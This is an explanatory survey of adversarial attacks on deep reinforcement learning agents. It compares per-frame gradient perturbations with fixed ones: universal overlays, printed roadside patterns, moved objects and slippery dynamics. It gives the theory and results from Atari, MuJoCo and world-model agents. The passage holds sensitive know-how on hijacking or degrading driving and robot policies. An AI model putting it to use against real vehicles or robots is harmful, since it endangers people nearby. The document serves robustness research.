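# Attacking deep reinforcement learning agents with perturbations fixed in the environment

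## What is a perturbation fixed in the environment?

A perturbation fixed in the environment is a change that an attacker makes once and does not adjust while a machine trained by deep reinforcement learning performs its task. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The change might be a printed pattern on a roadside sign, a traffic cone in an unusual spot, or a stretch of road with less grip than usual. An older and better-studied kind of attack intercepts the machine's camera feed and computes a new distortion for every frame. Both kinds work because a network that controls a car or a robot can fail badly on inputs that differ only a little from ones it handles well.

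### From world to action and back

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment*. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper on a widely used toolkit for such experiments, describes this cycle.

Take a car that has learned to follow a lane. The *state* of the world includes the car's position and speed, the other traffic and the grip of the road. The car's computer has no direct access to most of this. It gets an *observation*, here a camera frame. The *policy*, a neural network, turns the frame into an action such as a steering angle. The laws of motion then carry the car into a new state, and the camera takes another frame. In the notation of Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial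 Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, one step runs

$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\,O\,}\; x_t \;\xrightarrow{\,\pi\,}\; a_t \;\xrightarrow{\,T\,}\; s_{t+1}$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $O$ is the observation function (the camera), $x_t$ is the observation, $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ is the action and $T$ is the transition function (the physics).

This is a closed loop, so if the car steers slightly wrong, the next frame comes from a slightly different place, and the policy must act on a view that its own mistake produced. When an image classifier misreads one photograph, that doesn't change the next one.

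An *episode* is one run through the loop, from a starting state to some end such as a finish line, a crash or a time limit. The *return* is the total reward over the episode:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an Atari game, the return is usually the score. Most experiments on attacks measure the return with and without the perturbation.

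### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. In the example OpenAI uses to introduce the idea, adding a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon with high confidence.

The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which argues that the effect occurs because deep networks behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average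 absolute value of the weights, so even a small $\epsilon$ can change the sum a lot when there are many pixels.

A standard Atari policy takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can shift the weighted sum by about 28 times the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically shift the sum by only about 0.17 times the size of one weight.

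Real networks are only roughly linear, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to make the network's error worse. The resulting recipe is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The perturbation $\eta$ is added to the input $x$. $J$ is the cost that training minimizes, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct answer. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel changes by the full *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. Computing $\eta$ takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With a budget of 0.25 on a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%, though people can still read the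 altered digits.

### A new perturbation for every frame

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, brought this method to reinforcement learning. FGSM needs a correct answer $y$, but the frames of a video game aren't labeled with correct actions. So they assumed that the trained policy plays well, used the action it rated highest as $y$, and changed the frame in the direction that made that action look worse to the policy. They repeated this for every frame of the game.

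The attack was tested on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) against policies from three training algorithms. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Policies from DQN, which estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest, tended to lose the most return. Changing a few pixels by a lot instead lowered the return even further. In one Pong frame, the best change of this kind was to paint in a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also worked in most of the games, though less well.

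A perturbation of 0.001 is too small for an ordinary camera to record. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart, so the change disappears when the image is rounded to the nearest level. Huang and colleagues note that the altered frames then match the originals exactly. The attacker therefore has to add the perturbation to the policy's input after the camera has recorded the image. Huang and colleagues end by suggesting that well-placed paint on a road might confuse a lane-following car, but their experiments did not test physical changes of this kind.

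*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) provided an early hint that an attacker need not recompute the perturbation for every frame. In Pong, adding an FGSM perturbation to every tenth frame and leaving the frames between clean did little harm. Computing a perturbation at every tenth frame and applying it until the next one was ready worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. This suggests that having a perturbation in every frame matters more than recalculating it each time. However, the experiment covered only one game and one perturbation budget, and consecutive Pong frames look much alike, so a perturbation computed for one frame still works nine frames later.

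Researchers have continued to develop per-frame attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, so that it takes future rewards into account as well as the current frame. The paper criticizes this work for neglecting the connection between consecutive perturbations.

### What the perturbation is fixed to

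Perturbations differ in what they stay fixed to while the agent moves. This determines what an attacker needs access to and what the policy receives as input. The lane-following car illustrates each case.

| Fixed to | Driving example | As the car moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Noise injected into the camera feed | The attacker computes new noise for each frame |
| The image | A constant overlay on the camera feed | The same pixels change by the same amounts in every frame |
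| A place in the scene | A printed pattern on a roadside sign | The pattern grows and slants in the frame, then slides out of it |
| The starting arrangement of objects | A cone that somebody moved before the drive | The camera shows the cone accurately, in its new position |
| The physics | A slippery patch of road | The same steering produces a different motion |

**Noise in the feed** is the per-frame perturbation of Huang and colleagues. The policy receives $x_t+\eta_t$, with a different $\eta_t$ at each step. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) suggests how this might happen: malicious code in the software that processes the camera's images, or interference with a wireless link between a robot and its computer. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) points out that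 a perturbation is useless if computing it takes longer than the gap between two frames. Many policies also take in several recent frames at once, and the agent may already have stored clean copies of the earlier ones.

**The constant overlay** is a *universal perturbation*: the policy receives $x_t+\eta$, with the same $\eta$ every time. The idea comes from image classification, where Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

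$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\!\left[\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

The pattern's size, by some chosen measure, must stay under $\xi$, and adding the pattern must change the classifier's label $\hat k$ on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of natural images. The algorithm for finding one goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the result to the permitted size. This produced patterns for all six networks in the study, and a single pattern changed the label on roughly 78 to 94% of images that were not used to compute it. Tekgul and Marchal later showed that the same method can severely impair game-playing agents. The attacker doesn't have to compute the pattern during the drive, but still needs access to the camera feed to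 add it.

**The sign** needs no access to the car. It is the *carrier* of a *scene-fixed perturbation*, one that stays put in the world and therefore moves about in the image. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, spell out the geometry for a simulated racing car. The attacker has a flat pattern $\Delta o$ and a rectangle on the ground with fixed coordinates $\Phi$. At each step, the car's position, speed and steering angle, which they write together as $\delta_t$, determine where the rectangle falls in the current view. The simulation warps the pattern to fit and pastes it in:

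$$o_{mt}=o_t\odot(1-m_t)+m_t\odot \operatorname{warp}(\Delta o,\,p_t),\qquad p_t=\psi(\delta_t,\Phi)$$

In this formula, $o_t$ is the clean view, $p_t$ is the rectangle's place in it, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The important term is $\delta_t$. The car's position depends on how it steered earlier, which the pattern may have influenced. So an attacker has to design a sign for a series of views, some of which occur only if the sign has already influenced the steering. Buddareddygari and colleagues did this well enough to steer the car towards an end state they chose.

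**The cone** involves no false pixels. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, define this case by three conditions. Only objects in the environment change, and the agent's own state stays as it was. The change happens once, before the episode starts. And the new arrangement must be one that could have come about from the normal starting point, which rules out a cone hovering in mid-air. The attacker then solves

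$$\min_{\hat s^{e}_0}\ \rho(\pi,\hat s^{e}_0,s^{a}_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(s^{e}_0,\hat s^{e}_0)\le\epsilon$$

where $\rho$ is the expected return, $s^{a}_0$ is the agent's starting state, and $s^{e}_0$ and $\hat s^{e}_0$ are the normal and the altered arrangement. The distance $D$ has nothing to do with pixels. In Wang and Liu's own experiments, which use a cooking game, it counts how many items the attacker has put on counters or in pots. Moving one cone would cost one unit of budget, however much of the camera frame the cone fills.

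**The slippery patch** changes $T$, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, but may leave the camera image exactly as it was. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an altered road surface for driving. For robots, they describe a change in the body's weight distribution, which can make a robot fall over during movements that used to be safe.

Schott and colleagues divide attacks more coarsely, into those that alter observations and those that alter dynamics, because altered dynamics change the next state whatever the policy decides, whereas a false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision. An overlay is harmless to a car whose policy ignores it, but ice affects the car whatever its policy does. On this view, the sign belongs with the overlay even though it is a solid object, because the tyres never touch it.

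The cone is harder to classify because it could confuse the policy or simply be in the way. Schott and colleagues count changes to the positions of nearby vehicles as dynamics, whereas Wang and Liu aim to confuse the policy and assume that their changes do not directly hinder the agent. This assumption matters because parking a lorry across the lane would make the return collapse but reveal little about the policy.

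### The name

*Persistent global perturbation* is a general name for everything in the table except the per-frame noise. "Persistent" means that the change lasts the whole episode without the attacker revising it. The change does not have to stay in view. A sign stays in place after the car passes it, and it may have disrupted the agent's driving in the second or two when it was visible.

"Global" means that the same change must work in every state the agent reaches, whereas a per-frame attacker can prepare a separate change for each. For the sign, the cone and the slippery patch, it also means that the change has a position in the world and not just in the image. Buddareddygari and colleagues use the word in this sense when they refer to the pattern's "global coordinates". A global change can be small, since a billboard may fill a small corner of the frame.

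A per-frame attacker chooses a list of perturbations $\eta_1,\eta_2,\dots,\eta_T$ during the episode, while an attacker using a fixed perturbation chooses one $\eta$ before it begins. *Consistent Attack* (2022), which deals with agents that navigate by camera, builds the constant disturbance into the mathematical description of the task so that the attacker can optimise for what the paper calls its "persistent effect". The best overlay can do no more harm than the best per-frame attack with the same limit on pixel changes, because a per-frame attacker could repeat the overlay's pattern in every frame. This rule does not cover a sign, a cone or a patch of ice, because a limit on pixel changes does not measure them on the same scale.

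Few papers use the full name. Tekgul and Marchal call the perturbations "universal" and "state-agnostic", Buddareddygari and colleagues call theirs "static", and Wang and Liu use "environmental state perturbation". Other papers say "constant" or "physical". The labels also overlap. Wang and Liu use "static" for their own rearranged objects, for universal overlays and for the roadside pattern. The adjective in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide to which attack it studies, and readers have to check the method section to see what the perturbation is attached to.

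## How much does an attacker lose by keeping the perturbation fixed?

An attacker who fixes the perturbation in advance may lose none of the attack's effect or all of it, depending on whether the same perturbation can cause all of the agent's mistakes. If shifting the agent's view in one direction does harm in every state, revising the shift at each frame adds nothing. But no constant shift can cause both mistakes if one needs a shift up and the other a shift down.

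In most of the Atari experiments, an attacker loses little by keeping the perturbation fixed. But in one comparison on Space Invaders, a constant pattern needed roughly five to ten times the budget of a per-frame attack. In a 2026 test on agents with memory, a constant pattern beat most per-frame attacks in two tasks but fell far behind the best of them in Pong.

### Two optimisation problems

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the per-frame attacker with a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent interacting with its environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The SA-MDP adds a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing everything the attacker may show the agent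 in place of $s$. The agent chooses its action based on what it is shown, but the next state depends on that action and the true state.

Suppose the policy $\pi$ has finished training and no longer changes. The lowest return that a per-frame attacker can force from state $s$ then satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

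Here $\tilde s$ is the false state, $\pi(a\mid\tilde s)$ is the probability that the policy responds to it with action $a$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. The attacker works out which actions each permitted false state would provoke. Because of the term $\gamma V(s')$, the attacker counts later losses as well as the immediate one, so the best per-frame attacker may pass up a small harm now to bring the agent to a worse state.

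Zhang and colleagues prove that this equation has a single solution and that repeated substitution finds it. The attacker is effectively a second agent whose actions are forged observations and whose reward is the victim's loss. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains this attacker by reinforcement learning.

An attacker with a constant overlay makes one choice, before the episode starts:

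$$J_{\text{fixed}}=\min_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\eta)$$

The expectation covers whole episodes, including those parts of the world that the agent reaches only because $\eta$ has already misled it. Write $J_{\text{frame}}$ for the return under the best per-frame attack and $J_{\text{clean}}$ for the return with no attack. If $B(s)$ contains everything within $\epsilon$ of $s$, then

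$$J_{\text{frame}}\ \le\ J_{\text{fixed}}\ \le\ J_{\text{clean}}$$

The left inequality holds because a per-frame attacker can repeat the fixed overlay in every frame, and the right one holds because $\eta=0$ is a permitted overlay. By keeping the perturbation fixed, the attacker loses $J_{\text{fixed}}-J_{\text{frame}}$.

It follows that any guarantee against per-frame attacks also covers constant overlays with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues prove one such guarantee. The loss of return is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change that a permitted falsehood can make to the policy's action probabilities, where

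$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

and where the change is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak for agents that look far ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the best and worst possible returns differ by only 200 times the largest reward. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless the attacker can change the action probabilities by no more than about 1%.

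The inequality compares the best possible attackers, and real ones are often far from the best. FGSM, the one-step gradient method that Huang and colleagues applied to each frame, is designed only to spoil the current action. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks "myopic" and prove that they can miss the strongest attack. Stopping the agent from taking its best action may do less damage than leading it step by step into a trap, which requires planning. But planning takes a lot of computation when the observations are images, because the attacker has to learn which of an enormous number of possible images to show in each situation. A well-optimised fixed perturbation can therefore do more damage than per-frame perturbations computed with a quick method like FGSM.

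We also can't use the inequality to rank a printed sign against whole-frame noise, because the sign can turn the few pixels it covers from black to white.

### A line and two junctions

Two invented cases show the extremes. In both, the agent reads a single number, and the attacker may add a bias of at most 0.4 in either direction.

**An agent on a line** wants to be at position 0. At each step it reads its position $x_t$ plus the bias $b_t$, and moves a fraction $k$ of the way to where it believes 0 is:

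$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t+b_t),\qquad 0<k\le 1$$

Suppose the agent starts at 0 with $k=0.5$, and the attacker always adds $+0.4$. The agent reads 0.4 and moves to $-0.2$. It then reads 0.2 and moves to $-0.3$, then to $-0.35$, and so on. It settles near $-0.4$, where it reads 0 and stops moving.

A per-frame attacker can't hold it any further away. Whatever biases the attacker picks,

$$|x_{t+1}|\le(1-k)\,|x_t|+0.4k$$

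so an agent that starts within 0.4 of the goal stays within 0.4 of it. Revising the bias can even make the attack worse. If the attacker alternates between $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, the agent ends up swinging between about $-0.13$ and $+0.13$. Each push undoes part of the one before.

An agent at two junctions turns right if it reads a positive number and left if it reads a negative one. The true readings are $+0.3$ at the first junction and $-0.3$ at the second, and the agent is harmed only if it turns the wrong way at both. A per-frame attacker causes both wrong turns by adding $-0.4$ at the first junction, so that the agent reads $-0.1$, and $+0.4$ at the second, so that it reads $+0.1$.

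A constant bias $b$ spoils the first turn only if $b<-0.3$ and the second only if $b>0.3$. No number satisfies both conditions, so the constant attacker does no harm, however large its budget. But this result depends on how harm is defined. If a single wrong turn sent the agent over a cliff, a constant bias of $-0.4$ would do as much harm as any per-frame attack.

Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example of another attack that a fixed perturbation cannot reproduce. Their attacker shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. A policy that is optimal without an attacker then earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. Adding the same constant to every observation cannot swap two of them, because the two changes required are opposites.

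### From one number to many pixels

A camera frame gives the attacker thousands of numbers to change, and a constant pattern has more room than a constant bias. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the harm at frame $t$, which lists how much the harm grows as each pixel gets brighter. For small changes, with a limit of $\epsilon$ on every pixel, the total harm is roughly

$$\text{per-frame: }\ \epsilon\sum_t\|g_t\|_1\qquad\qquad\text{constant: }\ \epsilon\,\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|_1$$

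where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The per-frame attacker can brighten a pixel in one frame and darken it in the next, but the constant attacker must settle on one direction for each pixel. Suppose a pixel's gradient is $+3$ in one frame and $-1$ in another. The per-frame attacker gains $4\epsilon$ from it and the constant attacker $2\epsilon$.

If two frames are sensitive to different pixels, an attacker loses nothing by keeping the perturbation fixed, since one pattern can serve both. If the gradient directions are random from frame to frame, nearly all of the fixed perturbation's effect cancels. With 100 such frames and gradients of equal size, it would typically achieve about 8% of the total effect of perturbations chosen separately for each frame.

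This estimate takes the frames as given, although in a closed loop each mistake by the agent changes later frames. It still suggests constructing the perturbation by averaging the gradients over a recorded episode and keeping the sign of each entry of the average. Researchers have built attacks this way, with results that vary from game to game.

### Does it matter when the attacker commits?

An attacker who chooses a new perturbation for every frame can perturb different states differently, and can also perturb the same state differently each time the agent visits it. The theory of robust Markov decision processes separates these two freedoms, and against most trained policies only the first makes the attack stronger.

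In a robust Markov decision process, an agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set $\mathcal P$, and it plans for the worst member of that set. In the notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) describes an adversary who picks this member. A *static* adversary chooses once, while a *dynamic* adversary chooses again at every step. A 2024 overview, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the distinction to Iyengar and, independently, to Nilim and El Ghaoui.

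The key property of $\mathcal P$ is *rectangularity*. A set is rectangular by state if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of the choice at every other state:

$$\mathcal P=\mathcal P_{s_1}\times\mathcal P_{s_2}\times\cdots$$

The term "rectangular" comes from geometry, because any horizontal coordinate in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical one. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a small problem that has two decision points, with unknown probabilities $p$ and $p'$. The set of possible pairs $(p, p')$ is rectangular if the adversary can choose each probability separately, but not if $p$ must equal $p'$, because choosing one then determines the other.

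A stronger version, rectangularity by state and action, also lets the adversary choose separately for each action. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains the difference by timing. Under the stronger version, the adversary effectively sees the agent's action before choosing its worst consequence, whereas under rectangularity by state it has to commit before the agent acts.

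Grand-Clément proves that for a *stationary* policy, one that responds only to the current state,

$$\inf_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)=\min_{P\in\text{Rec}(\mathcal P)}R(\pi,P)$$

On the left, the adversary $\kappa$ may choose again at every step, after seeing the state and the history so far. On the right, the adversary commits in advance to one set of transition probabilities $P$, but picks it from $\text{Rec}(\mathcal P)$, the smallest rectangular set that contains $\mathcal P$. The two do equal harm because the dynamic adversary is solving its own Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that does the same thing on every visit to a state.

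The same applies to attacks on observations. Sun and colleagues point out that showing the policy $\tilde s$ in state $s$ has the same effect as replacing its response to $s$ with its response to $\tilde s$. A per-frame attacker makes this replacement separately in every state, so its set of choices is rectangular. A constant overlay links the choices across all states, as $p=p'$ does in Grand-Clément's example. The choices are also linked in the example with two junctions.

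The usual model of a per-frame attack is already fixed in one sense. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker shows the same false state whenever the true state recurs. FGSM meets this assumption because the network no longer changes, so the same frame always gives the same gradient. Unlike the overlay, such an attack has a separate perturbation for each state.

An attacker can recover some of that freedom by changing the world. Putting a different sign at each of the two junctions can add $-0.4$ at one and $+0.4$ at the other, even if both signs go up the day before. By the same argument, an attacker who can set the grip of every stretch of road separately loses nothing by doing so in advance, provided the car responds only to its current state. An attacker who can only choose one level of grip for the whole road is more restricted. A single sign falls between these cases. Its appearance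 changes as the car approaches, but the geometry that Buddareddygari and colleagues describe determines how, so the attacker can't choose the near view and the far view independently.

The result depends on the agent having no memory. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's warning that a stationary policy is not the best reply to a static adversary. An agent with memory can find out what the adversary chose and adjust to it. For example, if the agent on the line could see its rewards, it might notice that they peak when it reads 0.4 and start subtracting 0.4 from every reading. That correction would be useless against a bias that changed unpredictably. Fixing the perturbation may therefore weaken the attack in a second way, but only against agents that learn or adapt while they work.

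Losing rectangularity also makes the problem harder to solve. For convex sets, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* lists the rectangular problems as solvable in polynomial time and the general non-rectangular problem as NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The attacker has a related difficulty. A per-frame attacker can use a recursion because choosing the worst perturbation at one state doesn't restrict the choices at other states. An attacker with a single $\eta$ for all states can't work state by state and has to evaluate each candidate over whole episodes.

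Defenders sometimes use the per-frame attacker in place of a fixed one, which can make their agents too cautious. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that perturbations chosen independently for each state and action tend to be very severe. In their grid world, an agent that plans for the worst such perturbations avoids the path to its goal altogether. They mention searching instead for the single worst setting of the whole environment, but this is difficult because the set of possible settings is no longer convex.

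### The price in Atari games

In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin measured unusually directly how much an attacker loses by keeping the perturbation fixed. They attacked the same trained Space Invaders agents with per-frame and constant perturbations and recorded how large a perturbation each attack needed. Some agents used DQN and others Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. For the constant attack, they watched one clean episode, averaged the perturbations they would have used on its frames, and scaled the average to the permitted size.

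Attack budgets are given in brightness levels. They limit the overall size of the perturbation, so the attacker could change some pixels by more than the budget and others by less. The best per-frame attacks needed at most 0.2 levels to reduce both agents to the score of a player that acts at random. The constant attack needed about 1 level against Rainbow and about 2 against DQN. On this evidence, keeping the perturbation fixed requires a budget about five times as large against Rainbow and ten times as large against DQN.

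When Hussenot and colleagues instead limited how much each pixel could change, the constant attack was ineffective at every limit they tried, up to 3 levels. But Tekgul and Marchal found that constant attacks under the same kind of limit were highly effective in three other Atari games. They tested three ways to make these attacks.

**UAP-S** adapts the image-classification method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and keeps only the critical states, those in which the network rates some actions much higher than others. The search goes through these states as the original method goes through images, and stops once the perturbation changes the action in 95% of them or after a set number of rounds. The agent takes in four frames at once, and UAP-S computes a separate perturbation for each of the four positions.

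**UAP-O** works the same way but requires one pattern for all four places. It is the only one of the three that is strictly universal.

**OSFW(U)** averages the gradients over the first states of the recorded episode and takes the sign of each entry. It is a modified version of OSFW, an attack by Xiao and colleagues that computes a new pattern at the start of every episode and has to freeze the game while doing so. Like UAP-S, OSFW(U) has a separate pattern for each position in the stack.

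Tekgul and Marchal ran these attacks against DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They tested budgets of up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 brightness levels. FGSM, which was computed for every frame, did the most harm. UAP-S was second in almost every case, and it cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of agent and game once the budget reached 0.004. UAP-O needed about 0.006 to work well. At 0.01, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise of the same size had little effect.

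For the DQN agents, they also give exact returns, averaged over ten games, at this budget and two larger ones:

| Game and budget | No attack | FGSM, every frame | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | 21.0 | −19.9 | −20.8 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.05 | 21.0 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
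| Freeway, 0.02 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, 0.05 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Pong scores cannot fall below −21, so these budgets are too large to show much difference there. In Freeway at 0.01, keeping the perturbation fixed makes the attack slightly weaker, with UAP-O leaving the agent 4 of its original 34 points. Some constant patterns in Pong also did slightly more harm than FGSM at the same budget, so FGSM cannot be the best per-frame attack.

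Perturbations with the same per-pixel limit can also differ in overall size. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, whereas UAP-S and UAP-O add only as much as they need to change the action. Their patterns are fainter as a result, so the table may slightly overstate how much an attacker loses by keeping the perturbation fixed.

Constant attacks probably work better on Atari games than they would elsewhere, because the frames of one game look much alike, and so do its episodes. Tekgul and Marchal raise this concern about OSFW(U) in particular, because it relies on an average over a short run of frames. They tested it against an image classifier on ordinary photographs, and it changed the label on at most 30% of them. The search by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had achieved 78% at the same budget. So searching for a shared pattern matters far more when the images are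 more varied.

#### Computing time

An attack with a fixed perturbation does nearly all its computation before the game. Against the Pong agents, Tekgul and Marchal needed 11 to 42 seconds on average to prepare a UAP-S pattern, 56 to 138 seconds for UAP-O and 5 to 7 seconds for OSFW(U). Adding the finished pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds per frame, roughly 50 to 80 times as long.

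But the attacker had about 16 milliseconds to spare between frames, so FGSM was fast enough too. The original OSFW was too slow because it took more than 5 seconds in the middle of a game, during which the agent would pass through about 100 further states. The advantage of a fixed perturbation over FGSM is that the attacker never has to alter frames that the agent has already stored.

#### Simulated robots

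Tekgul and Marchal repeated the comparison on two walking tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The policies for these tasks output continuous forces instead of choosing from a list of actions. FGSM was the most harmful attack on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the constant pattern did more harm than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above.

To be reliable, all the attacks needed a perturbation budget of around 0.2, much larger than in Atari. Tekgul and Marchal attribute this to how they computed the attacks. The attacks lower the network's estimate of how well the agent is doing, but a policy may take a good action even when that estimate is poor. The ranking of the attacks on Walker2d may therefore reflect their shared weak objective more than any advantage of constant patterns. Preparing a pattern took about 9 seconds for Walker2d and 36 for Humanoid.

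### One mask for each action

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, found a compromise between constant and per-frame attacks. They compute one pattern, or mask, for each action that the agent can take. Adding the mask $\delta_a$ to the current frame should make the agent take action $a$, whatever the frame shows. To find it, they solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi\big(a\mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\,o_{1:t-1})\big)\right]$$

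over 10,000 recorded frames, with an extra term to control the overall size of the mask. In this formula, $o_t$ is the current frame, $o_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier ones, and $f$ is the function that combines them into the policy's input. The attacker alters only the newest frame and leaves the agent's memory alone.

During the game, the attacker runs a second policy of their own choosing, the *target policy*. At each step, the target policy picks an action, and the attacker adds the mask for that action. If the mask works, the agent takes the action the target policy picked.

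Hussenot and colleagues tested this in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The victim was a DQN agent, and the target policy was a Rainbow agent, which scores higher in these games. Raising the victim's score is a good test of control, because if the victim starts to score like Rainbow, the attacker must be directing its play and not merely disrupting it.

CopyCAT made the victim take the intended action more than 99% of the time, and the victim's score rose to Rainbow's level. Targeted FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for each frame, succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and did not bring the score up to Rainbow's in any of the three games. Even making the victim take the intended action 85% of the time was not enough to reproduce Rainbow's play, since a few wrong moves can undo the progress made by many correct ones.

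CopyCAT's precomputed masks beat FGSM's per-frame attack in this comparison, but the result is weak evidence of how much an attacker loses by keeping the perturbation fixed. CopyCAT optimises its masks over thousands of steps, whereas FGSM takes a single step for each frame. When Hussenot and colleagues attacked an untrained DQN with random weights, FGSM controlled it at least as well as CopyCAT did.

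CopyCAT is also only partly fixed. The masks don't change, but the attacker chooses among them at every step, which requires watching the game and running the target policy. At the two junctions, a CopyCAT attacker would have one mask for "left", $-0.4$, and one for "right", $+0.4$. Switching between them makes the agent turn the wrong way at both junctions, which no single bias can do. In SA-MDP terms, this is a per-frame attacker with only one mask per agent action to choose from.

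An attacker who prints a mask and leaves it in the world gives up this choice. But CopyCAT does show that a single pattern can force one particular action almost regardless of what else is in the frame. That would be enough for an attacker who needs only one action, such as "keep turning left".

### Agents with a memory

The agents discussed so far respond to at most the last few frames. Newer agents often build a *world model*, a learned internal summary of the situation that they update with each frame and use to predict what comes next. A perturbation in one frame may fade from this summary as new frames come in. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes which attacks work.

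They attacked DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, on three tasks: making a simulated figure walk, playing Pong, and surviving in Crafter, a simple open-ended game. Every attack could change each pixel by up to 24 brightness levels, about ten times the largest change allowed in Tekgul and Marchal's main Atari comparison. The attacks began at step 200 of episodes that could last 1,000 steps.

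One of the attacks was a single universal pattern. Four others compute a new perturbation for each frame. MAD looks for the change that most alters the policy's choice of action, and DAPGD does the same with a different measure of distance. PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues devised, trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, and Illusory penalises changes that would be easy to detect. The sixth attack is Wang and colleagues' own, CIVA. The table gives the percentage of the normal return that each attack removed:

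| Attack | Walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal pattern | 23.2 | 14.3 | 29.7 |
| MAD | 1.8 | 66.7 | 19.8 |
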